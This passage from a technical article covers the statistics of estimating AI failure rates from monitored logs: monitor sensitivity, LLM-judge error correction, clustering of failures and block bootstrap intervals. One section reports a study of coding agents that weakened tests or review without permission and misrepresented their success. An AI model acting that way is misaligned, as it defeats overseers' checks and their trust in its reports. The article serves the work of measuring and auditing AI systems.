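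Finding only one missed failure would leave the total very uncertain. If 90,000 sessions contained exactly one, the 95% interval for the number missed in the whole log would run from about 3 to 620, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 45% and 99%. Finding 25 missed failures, enough for a reasonably precise estimate, would take about 750,000 sessions. Even if auditors read 10,000 unflagged sessions and found nothing wrong, the log could still contain up to 3,000 missed failures, six times the number confirmed.

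Auditors can read fewer sessions by concentrating on risky ones. At Pinterest, an item's chance of being selected for labelling depends on how many people saw it and on a risk score from the company's safety models. Analysts then weight each item by the inverse of that chance, so over-sampling risky items does not bias the estimate. If a similar score placed 80% of the sample log's missed failures in the riskiest 1% of sessions, auditors would need to read only about 1,100 of those sessions for a 95% chance of finding a missed failure. They would still have to sample the other 99%, because some kinds of failure may get low scores. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues give every item some chance of selection, even if it has no score.

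#### Comparing two detectors

Comparing the results of two independent detectors can also help estimate how many failures both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. If detector A finds *a* failures, detector B finds *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, then A has caught a share *c*/*b* of the failures B found. If A catches the same share of all failures, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*.

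Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations separately. One found 15 defects and the other found 9, including 8 that both found. The formula estimates the total as 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17. Together the two people found 16, which leaves an estimated one defect that neither found.

The formula is valid only if the detectors miss failures independently of each other. In practice, both tend to catch the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. In the worst case, two monitors for the sample log would catch the same 500 failures and miss the same 333, and the formula would give a total of 500 and a sensitivity of 100%.

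A monitor that uses the same model as the system it checks, or a close relative, is likely to make the same mistakes as that system. Adding a third model from the same family would increase agreement without finding the failures they all miss. Comparing the monitor's results with a different kind of evidence, such as user complaints or a later check of the customer's database, is more informative, though complaints also miss failures. Pinterest found that user reports correlated only weakly with its measured rates.

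### Sessions that nobody monitored

Sensitivity applies only to failures in sessions that the monitor processes. Some sessions may never reach it, for example because the monitor times out or a customer's contract forbids logging. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on human audits of model answers, separates what labels establish on their own from what random sampling adds. On their own, labels give no information about unchecked answers, so the worst case has to count all of those answers as wrong.

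For a rare failure, this worst case can be far above the original bound. If 1% of the sample log's sessions went unmonitored, the worst-case critical-failure rate is 1 in 100. Even if the monitor skipped only 1,000 of the 10 million sessions, the worst-case rate is 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times the original bound of 3 in 10 million.

Few assessors would believe that every unmonitored session failed, but they need a reason to assume a lower failure rate. If the monitor skipped 1% of sessions at random, the bound rises only from 3 to 3.03 in 10 million. If the skipped sessions fail up to 100 times as often as the others, perhaps because the monitor times out on long, complicated tasks, the bound is about 6 in 10 million. These bounds assume that the monitor catches every failure in the sessions it checks. Auditing some of the skipped sessions would help assessors choose between the two assumptions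 about how often those sessions fail.

### Language models as judges

Many operators now use a language model to judge sessions, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 adapt the Rogan-Gladen correction to this practice. Their methods all need a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled, to estimate the judge's error rates.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set. If the sample log's 60% sensitivity was estimated from 100 known failures, the paper's variance formula gives a range of about 680 to 985 moderate failures. Chance variation in the 500 confirmed failures alone would give a range of only about 760 to 905. A longer log would narrow the second range but would not reduce the uncertainty about sensitivity.

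Calibration sets of the usual size work better for common events than for rare ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Those results are a reasonable basis for correcting a rate of, say, 20%, but they would be useless for correcting the rate of raw alerts in the sample log. Even a judge that made no mistakes on 94 good sessions could have a false-positive rate of up to about 3%, which is 300 times the sample log's alert rate.

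An operator may want to show only that the failure rate is below some threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that failure threshold into an alert threshold, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. In the sample log, a rate of 1 moderate failure in 10,000 sessions would mean 1,000 failures, which would produce 600 real alerts alongside the 1,000 false ones. To claim a lower rate, the operator would need fewer than about 1,600 raw alerts.

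If the operator knew the monitor's error rates exactly, allowing for chance would lower the limit to about 1,530 alerts, and the log, with 1,500, would pass. If the operator instead estimated the error rates from 100 known failures and a million good sessions, the limit would drop to about 1,400 and the log would fail, even though its true failure rate of 0.83 in 10,000 satisfies the claim. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating the error rates the "oracle gap", and found it in every practical method they compared.

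#### When the judge's error rates change

The correction gives wrong estimates if the judge's error rates differ between the calibration set and the logged sessions. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the mix of material changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a case where the errors also depended on which model wrote the answer.

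Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and two larger models judged their responses. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw verdicts put it about 12 or 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded a tie.

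This happened because both judges were much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. A judge can evidently be weak on a particular model without being related to it, since Mistral Large was no better at judging Gemma's answers than the other judge, which was itself a Gemma model. Calibrating the judge separately for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead to between 13 and 15 points.

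A monitor's error rates measured on one release may therefore be wrong for the next, and they can also vary within a release. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) divide answers into groups by the judge's stated confidence and estimate the error rates separately in each group, within limits set by the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tried. The gain was largest when human labels were scarce, as they usually are for a new release.

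#### Misconduct in coding-agent sessions

In August 2026, researchers used a language-model judge to measure two kinds of misconduct in 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Among the sessions from a public dataset, the judge found that 1.9% contained severe cases of agents weakening tests or review without permission, and 1.8% contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success. The researchers refined the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, compared its verdicts with hand labels on a small set, and had a second model argue against each severe finding. They then reviewed the disagreements themselves.

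These checks were aimed mainly at false positives, so they are better evidence that the cases found are real than that few were missed. The researchers found omissions harder to detect than active misconduct. If the judge caught 60% of severe cases and wrongly flagged no sessions, a measured rate of 1.9% would mean a true rate of 3.2%. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the sessions without a severe case, the true rate would be 1.5%. Without both error rates, a reader can't tell whether the published figure is too high or too low.

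### How the definition of failure changes the rate

The correction assumes that everyone agrees on what the monitor should catch. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) shows how much the failure rate depends on the definition of failure. Broadwater gave two models the same 90 prompts, most of them designed to test safety, and collected 100 answers to each prompt from each model. A language-model judge sorted each model's 9,000 answers into categories, and Broadwater calculated the failure rate under three definitions.

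| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma's rate relative to GPT-OSS's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 times |
| Also answers that do not clearly refuse a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 times |
| Also incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 times |

Gemma often failed to refuse clearly but gave almost no incoherent answers, while 6.1% of GPT-OSS's answers were incoherent. Including unclear refusals therefore nearly quadrupled Gemma's rate, and including incoherent answers more than quadrupled GPT-OSS's. Gemma's rate is higher under every definition, but it ranges from 2.5 to 11.4 times GPT-OSS's depending on which definition a buyer uses.

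Under the second definition, the judge also had to count an answer to a harmful request as a failure unless it refused explicitly, even if the answer was safe. Broadwater checked 100 randomly chosen verdicts by hand and recommended a further audit of borderline cases under this rule. Even if all 100 verdicts were right, the check could not rule out a 3% error rate, which is more than twice GPT-OSS's 1.3% rate of harmful answers.

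### Records that leave out the type of failure

A log can count every failure correctly and still support too strong a claim because it does not record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this problem for software that decides whether a driverless car should go ahead with a planned manoeuvre. The software can intervene needlessly (a false positive) or fail to intervene when it should (a false negative). Both are failures of the software being assessed, and they assume that the log counts them accurately. A coarse log records only the total number of failures, while a detailed one records the number of each type.

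Salako and Muhammad used conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the worst case among justifiable priors. In their example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the software fails no more than about once in 10¹⁰ decisions and wants 95% confidence in a somewhat weaker bound. As long as the software has no failures, the two kinds of log require the same number of clean decisions.

After a single failure, the detailed and coarse logs lead to different estimates. Suppose the software made about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, just enough for 95% confidence in the bound, and then failed once. With the detailed log, the assessor needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to restore that confidence, roughly a thousand times the estimate from the coarse log. This figure assumes that the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type of failure, which Salako and Muhammad set at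 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the two types combined, no number of further correct decisions is enough.

If the log shows that the failure was a needless intervention, a sceptical assessor can argue that reliable software of this kind would almost never intervene needlessly, and that its rare failures would nearly all be of the other type. On that assumption, the observed failure is strong evidence that the software is unreliable. The assessor cannot make this argument with a coarse log, because the calculation then treats all failures alike.

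Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees the lowest confidence only for the evidence and statistical model it uses, so it does not correct for details missing from the log, such as whether a failure was a false positive or a false negative. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures between these two types and reporting the lowest result. For two failures of unknown type, an assessor would calculate it for two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each.

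The reliability targets in the example are illustrative, and the model does not cover mistaken labels. Even so, the model shows that the detail missing from the sample log matters only once a critical failure occurs. The operator then needs to know whether the system did something harmful or failed to act when it should have.

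## Measuring how far the observations repeat one another

Every formula so far has treated the sample log's 10 million sessions as independent. But sessions that share a cause tend to fail or succeed together, so a log usually provides less information than the same number of independent sessions would. The effective sample size is the number of independent sessions that would estimate the failure rate as precisely as the logged sessions do. To examine this dependence separately from missed failures, an assessor can start with the 500 confirmed moderate failures.

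### What sessions have in common

Two sessions can both go wrong because they share a user, a conversation, a prompt template, a server, an outage or a release. In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic, Claude's developer, later attributed the decline to three infrastructure bugs in a published post-mortem. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 over four days and from Sonnet 4 over nine. The third bug, in a compiler, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

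If Sonnet 4 had handled 100,000 requests in that worst hour, the routing error would have affected 16,000 of them, and all 16,000 would be evidence of one bug. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the error sent requests to the wrong servers. When a router also keeps sending each user to the same server, the bad answers are concentrated in a few accounts while everyone else's sessions look normal.

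Anthropic's internal checks missed the bugs at first, and the company identified them only after many users had complained, so missed failures can also come in bursts.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault that repeated within sessions. In March 2026, the company changed its coding agent, Claude Code, so that when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the agent would discard the model's old reasoning once. A bug made it keep discarding reasoning at every later turn, which left the model forgetful for the rest of the session. Two other changes that spring affected different parts of the traffic at different times, and the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

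One cause can also produce several bursts. OpenAI (2026) reported that an incompatible configuration update on 25 July 2026 raised error rates across its products for about 51 minutes and then, just over an hour and a half later, for another 34 minutes. An assessor who used the gap to separate events would count two events, even though the same update caused both bursts.

Incidents like these are a normal part of running a large service. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 serious incidents in systems that serve language models and noted that such incidents can disrupt thousands of requests. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. Many failures in a log may therefore have little to do with the model itself.

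### From correlation to effective sample size

Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the *i*-th session in order of time fails and 0 otherwise. Each *x*ᵢ has variance σ² = *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the failure rate, and the estimate of *p* is the average of all *n* values.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. In a stationary log, the covariance of two sessions depends only on how many places apart they are. At a distance, or lag, of *k* places it equals ρₖσ², where ρₖ is the autocorrelation at that lag. Three sessions contain two neighbouring pairs and one pair two places apart, so their total has variance σ²(3 + 4ρ₁ + 2ρ₂). In general, *n* sessions contain *n* − *k* pairs at lag *k*. Turning the total into an average divides its variance by *n*², which gives the formula in Lancaster University's notes on time series:

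Var(average) = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − *k*/*n*) ρₖ], summed over *k* from 1 to *n* − 1

If the autocorrelations die out long before *k* gets near *n*, the factor (1 − *k*/*n*) is close to 1 wherever it matters, and the bracket becomes 1 + 2Σρₖ. An average of independent sessions would have variance σ² divided by their number. The number that gives the same variance as the log is therefore

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + 2Σρₖ)

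In a common special case, geometric decay, each extra step multiplies the autocorrelation by the same number *r*, so that ρₖ = *r*ᵏ. The sum is then *r*/(1 − *r*), and the formula simplifies to *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). With *r* = 0.5, the sample log's 10 million sessions provide as much evidence as about 3.3 million independent ones. With *r* = 0.9, they provide as much as about 526,000.

When failures are rare, the denominator is roughly the average size of the burst that a failure belongs to. If one session fails, the probability that the session *k* places later also fails is *p* + ρₖ(1 − *p*), so ρₖ is roughly the extra probability of failure. Adding up ρₖ over all lags gives the expected number of extra failures after a given failure, and the same number is expected before it. When *r* = 0.9, each failure comes with an average of nine others after it and nine before it, so the denominator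 is 1 + 9 + 9 = 19. If each failure has a 10% chance of being the last in its burst, bursts contain ten failures on average, but a failure picked at random belongs to a burst of 19 on average because longer bursts contain more of the failures.

The faulty update that might have caused 400 of the 500 moderate failures in one afternoon is a more extreme case. Those 400 failures belong to a single burst and the other hundred each stand alone, so the burst size averaged over all failures is (400 × 400 + 100 × 1)/500, or about 320. The log then provides about as much evidence as 31,000 independent sessions with fewer than two failures. Counting separate events would instead give about a hundred independent failures, which is far too many for estimating the failure rate, because the total depends almost entirely on whether an update like this one happens, and the log contains only one example.

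### Sessions from the same account

Two sessions from one account can resemble each other however far apart they are in the log, so accounts need a different sum. Suppose every account has *m* sessions, any two of them have correlation ρ, and sessions from different accounts are independent. The variance of one account's total number of failures is then

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

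The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) traces the design effect to the survey statistician Kish, who used it in 1965 for surveys that sampled people within neighbourhoods. The paper applies it to texts written by the same person.

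With 500 sessions per account and ρ = 0.01, the sample log has a design effect of 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6, and an effective sample size of about 1.7 million. The standard error of the count of 500 moderate failures rises from 22 to 55.

A correlation of 0.01 is strong for failures this rare. Once one session in an account has failed, each of the other 499 has about a 1% chance of failing, compared with 0.005% for sessions in general. An account with one known failure therefore has about five more on average. If every affected account had the same number of failures, the 500 failures would fall in about 83 accounts, with six in each.

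| Correlation within an account | Extra failures that accompany each failure | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 9.5 million |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.7 million |
| 0.01 | 5 | 6 | 1.7 million |
| 0.1 | 50 | 51 | 196,000 |

More sessions from the same accounts would add little evidence. At ρ = 0.01, doubling every account's use would raise the effective sample size only from 1.7 million to 1.8 million. The limit for these 20,000 accounts is 2 million, the number of accounts divided by ρ, however much they are used. Doubling the number of accounts instead would double the effective sample size.

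A similar ceiling applies when operators ask a language model to judge the same session several times. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge whether answers matched a reference answer, with ten verdicts on each. In the set where about half the answers were correct, the correlation between verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten verdicts therefore carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and under their statistical model, adding more verdicts would never raise that figure above two.

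Replies to the same prompt also form clusters. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked each of four models the same 120 questions five times, such as who is the best estate agent in a given city, and recorded whether each reply named a person. The correlation among the 20 replies to a question was 0.258, so the 2,400 replies provided as much information as 407 independent ones. The design effect was 5.9, almost the same as the sample log's, because the correlation was much higher but the clusters were much smaller.

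Ignoring clusters can also make an inconclusive comparison look conclusive. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that 432 questions would have been enough to distinguish the models ranked fourth and fifth on a benchmark if the questions were independent. Allowing for correlation within the benchmark's 14 categories raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contained.

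Most services have a few very heavy users, whose sessions can greatly increase the design effect. Anglin notes that the average cluster size is a reasonable substitute for *m* when clusters differ in size, but it is a poor one when the differences are extreme. The exact calculation replaces *m* with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by *n*. If 200 of the sample log's 20,000 accounts produced half the sessions and the others shared the rest equally, the average would still be 500, but the exact calculation would use about 12,600. At ρ = 0.01, the design effect would be 127 instead of 6, and the log would provide as much information as about 79,000 independent sessions.

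### Estimating dependence from rare failures

In practice, the assessor has to estimate ρ from a few hundred failures. The simplest check compares the variance of the daily failure counts with their mean. If failures are independent and traffic is steady, the number per day approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The sample log averages 3.3 moderate failures a day, so the variance would then also be about 3.3. Over 150 days, the ratio of variance to mean would usually fall between about 0.8 and 1.25 by chance. A ratio of 4 would mean that failures cluster within days, with a design effect of about 4 from that clustering alone. Changes in traffic also raise the ratio, so the assessor should allow for them first.

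Daily failure counts can look independent even when failures cluster within accounts. An account in the sample log has only three or four sessions a day, so at ρ = 0.01 each failure comes with an average of only about 0.02 more in the same account that day. The variance-to-mean ratio of the daily counts would be about 1.02, too close to 1 to detect the clustering. Counting failures by account reveals it. If the 500 failures were independent, they would fall in about 494 accounts, and only about six of those would have two failures. If they instead fell in 83 or 84 accounts, the variance-to-mean ratio across accounts would be about 6.

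The assessor should therefore repeat the count for each thing that sessions share, including servers, prompt templates and releases. If 100 servers had each handled 100,000 sessions, each should have about five moderate failures, and a server with 50 would need an explanation. Extra failures from different causes add up, so if each failure comes with five more from the same account and four more from the same outage, the design effect is 10 and the log provides as much evidence as 1 million independent sessions. A failure that shares both the account and the outage should count only once.

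Anglin estimates ρ by analysis of variance, which compares the variation between clusters with the variation inside them. The estimate is unreliable when failures are rare. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that for yes-or-no outcomes ρ depends on how common the outcome is, and that estimates of it are often very imprecise, especially with few clusters. A value of ρ measured on moderate failures may therefore be wrong for critical ones, and the sample log has no critical failures to estimate a separate value from.

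The same difficulty arises in studies of maternal deaths. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* cites an analysis of five community trials in which the correlation for maternal death ranged from 0 to 0.00051. The researchers who did that analysis thought estimates for such rare outcomes were unlikely to be reliable. Average cluster size in the trials ranged from 3,934 to 27,953 people. At the largest size, a correlation of 0 would give a design effect of 1 and a correlation of 0.00051 would give about 15, so an assessor would need an estimate accurate to the fourth decimal place.

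The number of clusters limits what an assessor can learn from them. *GYROval* (2026) cites a conventional minimum of about 50, below which the usual estimates of variance tend to be too low. In comparisons of 11 to 20 models, tests designed for a 5% false alarm rate have an actual rate of 8 to 12%. The sample log has plenty of accounts but only five releases, so it provides very little evidence about how much failure rates vary between releases.

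### Small correlations that add up

Autocorrelations between single sessions are a poor guide because each can be far too small to detect. Suppose an intermittent fault doubles the usual failure rate for the 50,000 sessions (about 18 hours of use) after any failure. The autocorrelation is then only 0.00005 at each lag up to 50,000 sessions. At any one of these lags, the sample log would contain 0.05 pairs of failures on average, compared with 0.025 if failures were independent, so most lags would have no pairs. But the 50,000 autocorrelations add up to 2.5, which gives a design effect of 1 + 2 × 2.5 = 6, as large as the one from accounts.

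Grouping the sessions reveals this dependence. *Uniform sampling of steady states in metabolic networks* (2013), which addresses the same problem in computer simulations, divides the series into larger and larger blocks and compares variances until their ratio levels off. In the example of the intermittent fault, the ratio of variance to mean would be about 4.1 for daily counts and 5.7 for weekly ones, close to the final value of 6. But the log contains only 21 full weeks, so the weekly ratio would be much less certain. Computing intervals by block resampling also requires blocks long enough to contain most of the dependence.

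The assessor can also check whether bad days tend to follow one another by computing the autocorrelation of the daily counts. With 150 days, chance alone can produce values up to about 0.16 in either direction. A correlation of 0.3 between one day's count and the next would therefore suggest that bad days cluster, while 0.1 would be inconclusive.

The assessor has to add up the estimated autocorrelations only to a chosen lag before putting the total into the formula. The estimates use deviations from the log's own average, and those deviations add up to zero. With the usual estimator, including every possible lag therefore makes the denominator zero or very near zero whatever the data, and the effective sample size becomes absurdly large. *Properties of the quantum vacuum in non-abelian gauge theories* (2026) describes a related problem in physics simulations, where the noise at long lags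 is much larger than the autocorrelation itself. The chosen lag needs to be long enough to capture the real dependence but short enough that noise doesn't swamp the total.

### Dependence slower than the log

An assessor cannot detect dependence that lasts longer than the log. Suppose an accounting assistant fails three times as often in tax season, and its 150-day log covers only other months. Every session in the log then shares the same favourable conditions. The daily failure counts would vary no more than expected by chance, so their variance-to-mean ratio would be close to 1. The assessor would find no sign of dependence in any diagnostic, even though the failure rate could triple in the following months.

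*Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) notes that a series with an autocorrelation close to 1 is essentially a single observation. When every ρₖ equals 1, the bracket in the full variance formula adds up to *n*, so the effective sample size is exactly one. Likewise, a log of 10 million sessions provides only one observation of the conditions that stay fixed throughout, however precisely it measures the failure rate under them.

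Series with long memory fall between these extremes. Their autocorrelations shrink, but too slowly for their sum to converge. *The Long Memory of Order Flow in the Foreign Exchange Spot Market* (2015) describes the case where ρₖ falls roughly as *k*⁻ᵅ, with α between 0 and 1. The effective sample size then grows only in proportion to *n*ᵅ. If α is 0.5, an operator needs four times as many sessions to double the effective sample size. Multiplying *n* by a fixed discount therefore overstates how much evidence a longer log provides.

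An assessor can use older logs from the same service to check whether the failure rate has changed over longer periods. Without them, the assessor has to either limit the claim to conditions like those during the 150 days or justify an allowance for slow changes on other grounds.

### Prompts and answers in red-team tests

Tests before release raise the same questions on a smaller scale. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the arithmetic behind the rule of three to clean results, in which no harmful output is found. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, the chance of a clean result on 299 independent prompts is below 5%. AdvBench, a public set of adversarial prompts, has more than that, with 520. But if the rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean result on AdvBench would occur 59% of the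 time, so it would be weak evidence of safety.

Those figures assume independent prompts, but test writers often produce many prompts from a modest number of templates. Using an assumed rather than measured correlation of 0.1 among prompts of the same family, Kaur gets a design effect of 1.9 for families of ten and 3.4 for families of 25. Even a little clustering can change a conclusion. At a design effect of 1.9, AdvBench's 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts, which is fewer than the 299 needed even at a harm rate of 1%.

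Skilled testers who adapt as they go produce even fewer independent trials. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the answer to the last, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

Kaur also examines a result that Anthropic published for Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. Treating the prompts as independent, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such a response. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users receive individual answers, and the published count does not give the rate per answer.

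If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts could have produced 4 to 20 harmful answers, or 0.24 to 1.2% of the total. Anthropic mentioned that about half the sampled answers to one flagged prompt were bad, which suggests that answers to the same prompt tend to fail together. Kaur's interval for prompts also has a weakness, because it treats all 328 as independent. If they came from families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide only as much information as about 173 independent prompts.

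In a preliminary review of nine documents published by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the documents gave the information needed to judge dependence. Kaur asks developers to publish the unit of analysis, the number of answers per prompt, the correlation within clusters and the effective sample size. They should not put the effective sample size into the exact interval formula, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials and the design effect describes only the variance. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the raw counts beside a second interval from a method that models the clustering directly.

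## Computing an interval from dependent observations

When a log contains many failures, an assessor can estimate the uncertainty by resampling the log, without first assuming a value for the correlation. The sample log's 500 moderate failures are enough to do this. If they were independent, the count would have a standard error of √500, or about 22, and a 95% interval would run from 456 to 544, or 1.96 standard errors either side. Over 10 million sessions, that is a failure rate between 1 in 21,900 and 1 in 18,400.

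### Why resampling single sessions gives too narrow an interval

The bootstrap is a general way to estimate how much a result would vary if someone collected the data again. In the simplest version, a computer draws 10 million sessions at random from the log, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some sessions appear several times and others not at all. It counts the failures in this resampled log and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the counts.

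Every draw has the same 500-in-10-million chance of picking a failure, and the draws are independent. The counts therefore have a standard error of 22, and the interval is again 456 to 544. The interval would be the same if all 500 failures had happened in one afternoon or to one customer, because drawing single sessions at random removes any pattern in when the failures occurred and whom they affected.

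Suppose the failures cluster in time. The daily counts average 3.3, but their variance is 10, three times the mean. Bad days also tend to follow one another, with a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive days that halves with each extra day of separation. Clustering within days triples the variance of the total compared with independent failures. The correlation between days triples it again, because (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) is 3.

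The variance is then nine times what it would be if sessions were independent, and the standard error is 67 failures instead of 22. The correct interval is about 369 to 631 failures, or between 1 in 27,100 and 1 in 15,800 sessions. An interval that treats sessions as independent is a third as wide and would contain the true rate only about half the time, instead of 95%.

### Resampling blocks of time

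The remedy is to draw runs of consecutive observations instead of single ones. Künsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, set out this method, now known as the moving-block bootstrap. For the sample log's 150 daily counts, it works as follows:

1. Choose a block length, such as seven days.
2. List every run of seven consecutive days: days 1 to 7, days 2 to 8, and so on, for 144 overlapping blocks.
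3. Draw blocks at random, putting each one back, and join them end to end until they cover 150 days. This takes 22 blocks, with the last one cut short.
4. Add up the failures in the artificial log.
5. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the totals.

Each artificial log now includes or omits a bad week as a whole, so the totals vary more. A seven-day block contains 23 failures on average, and if failures were independent, the variance of the block totals would also be about 23. If the variance were 210, about nine times as large, the method would give the interval of 369 to 631.

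In the example, seven-day totals vary somewhat less than that, because a block captures only part of the dependence. *Bootstraps for Time Series* (Bühlmann, 2002) shows that the method in effect sums the correlations between observations, giving them less weight the further apart the observations are. With seven-day blocks, the correlation between neighbouring days gets six sevenths of its proper weight, and correlations between days a week or more apart get none.

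The joins between blocks always fall after day 7, day 14 and so on, so the artificial log is not stationary even if the real one is. *The stationary bootstrap* (Politis and Romano, 1994) solves this by making the block lengths random. The computer starts on a random day. At each step, it moves to the next day in the log with probability 6/7 and jumps to a new random day with probability 1/7, treating day 1 as the day after day 150. The blocks last seven days on average, and a join is equally likely at any point.

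### Choosing the block length

Short blocks separate observations whose dependence the assessor wants to preserve, but the log contains few blocks long enough to keep them together. The table shows the average result the moving-block bootstrap would give across many logs with the clustering pattern described above.

| What the computer resamples | Estimated variance, relative to independent failures | Typical 95% interval |
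|---|---:|---:|
| Single sessions | 1.0 | 456 to 544 |
| Single days | 2.9 | 425 to 575 |
| 7-day blocks | 6.8 | 385 to 615 |
| 15-day blocks | 7.2 | 382 to 618 |
| 30-day blocks | 6.7 | 386 to 614 |
| Correct answer | 9.0 | 369 to 631 |

No block length gives the true variance. The estimate falls again for 30-day blocks because the method measures how far each block's average is from the log's own average, and with only five blocks, each one shifts the log's average noticeably towards its own. The estimate is also less stable with longer blocks: it typically varies from log to log by about a quarter of the true variance with seven-day blocks and by about half with 30-day blocks.

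Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, derived the length that best balances these two errors. Let *R*(*k*) be the covariance between days *k* apart, *g* the sum of *R*(*k*) over all lags, positive and negative, and *G* the same sum with each term multiplied by the distance |*k*|. For *n* days, the best length is

*b* = (2*G*²*n*/*D*)^(1/3)

where *D* is (4/3)*g*² for fixed blocks. In the example, *g* is 30 and *G* is 40, which gives 7.4 days. The cube root means that a log eight times as long calls for blocks only twice as long.

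With real data, the assessor must estimate *g* and *G* from the log. Politis and White find the lag after which the estimated autocorrelations stay close to zero for at least five lags in a row, double it, and ignore autocorrelations at longer lags. Software can do this automatically, but they advise also looking at a plot. In one simulated series of 500 observations, their rule put the cut-off at 6 lags. Requiring six small autocorrelations in a row instead of five moved it to 12, and slightly widening the definition of "close to zero" moved it to 1. They would choose 1 because it is the simplest. For a safety claim, trying several plausible block lengths and reporting the widest interval is more cautious.

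The original formula for the stationary bootstrap was wrong because it relied on an earlier variance calculation in which Nordman (2009) found an error. In *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"* (2009), Patton, Politis and White replaced *D* for that method with 2*g*², which gives an average block of 6.4 days in the example. In one of their test cases, the recommended average length rose from 2.8 observations to 5.7, partly because they also fixed a numerical error. An assessor who uses older software should check which formula it contains.

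The correction also showed that the stationary bootstrap's mean squared error in large samples is about 1.3 times that of fixed blocks, not the two to three times reported in the 2004 paper.

Even with the right formula, intervals tend to be too narrow when observations are positively correlated. Patton and colleagues simulated 1,000 series of 200 observations with a correlation of 0.7 between neighbours. The true variance was 11.1, but the estimates averaged 8.2 with fixed blocks and 7.7 with the stationary bootstrap, which makes intervals 14% and 17% too narrow. With 800 observations, the shortfall was 8 or 9%. Bühlmann reports that under long memory, the block bootstrap needs a further correction that depends on a rate of convergence, which is usually unknown.

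### Resampling whole accounts

To capture dependence within accounts, the assessor can build each artificial log by drawing 20,000 accounts at random with replacement and keeping all the sessions of every account drawn. Blocks of time capture this dependence poorly because one account's sessions are spread over many blocks. With the within-account correlation of 0.01 used earlier, resampling accounts gives a variance six times the independent value and an interval of about 393 to 607. If accounts differ in size, the artificial logs will contain different numbers of sessions, so the assessor should compare the logs' failure rates instead of their counts.

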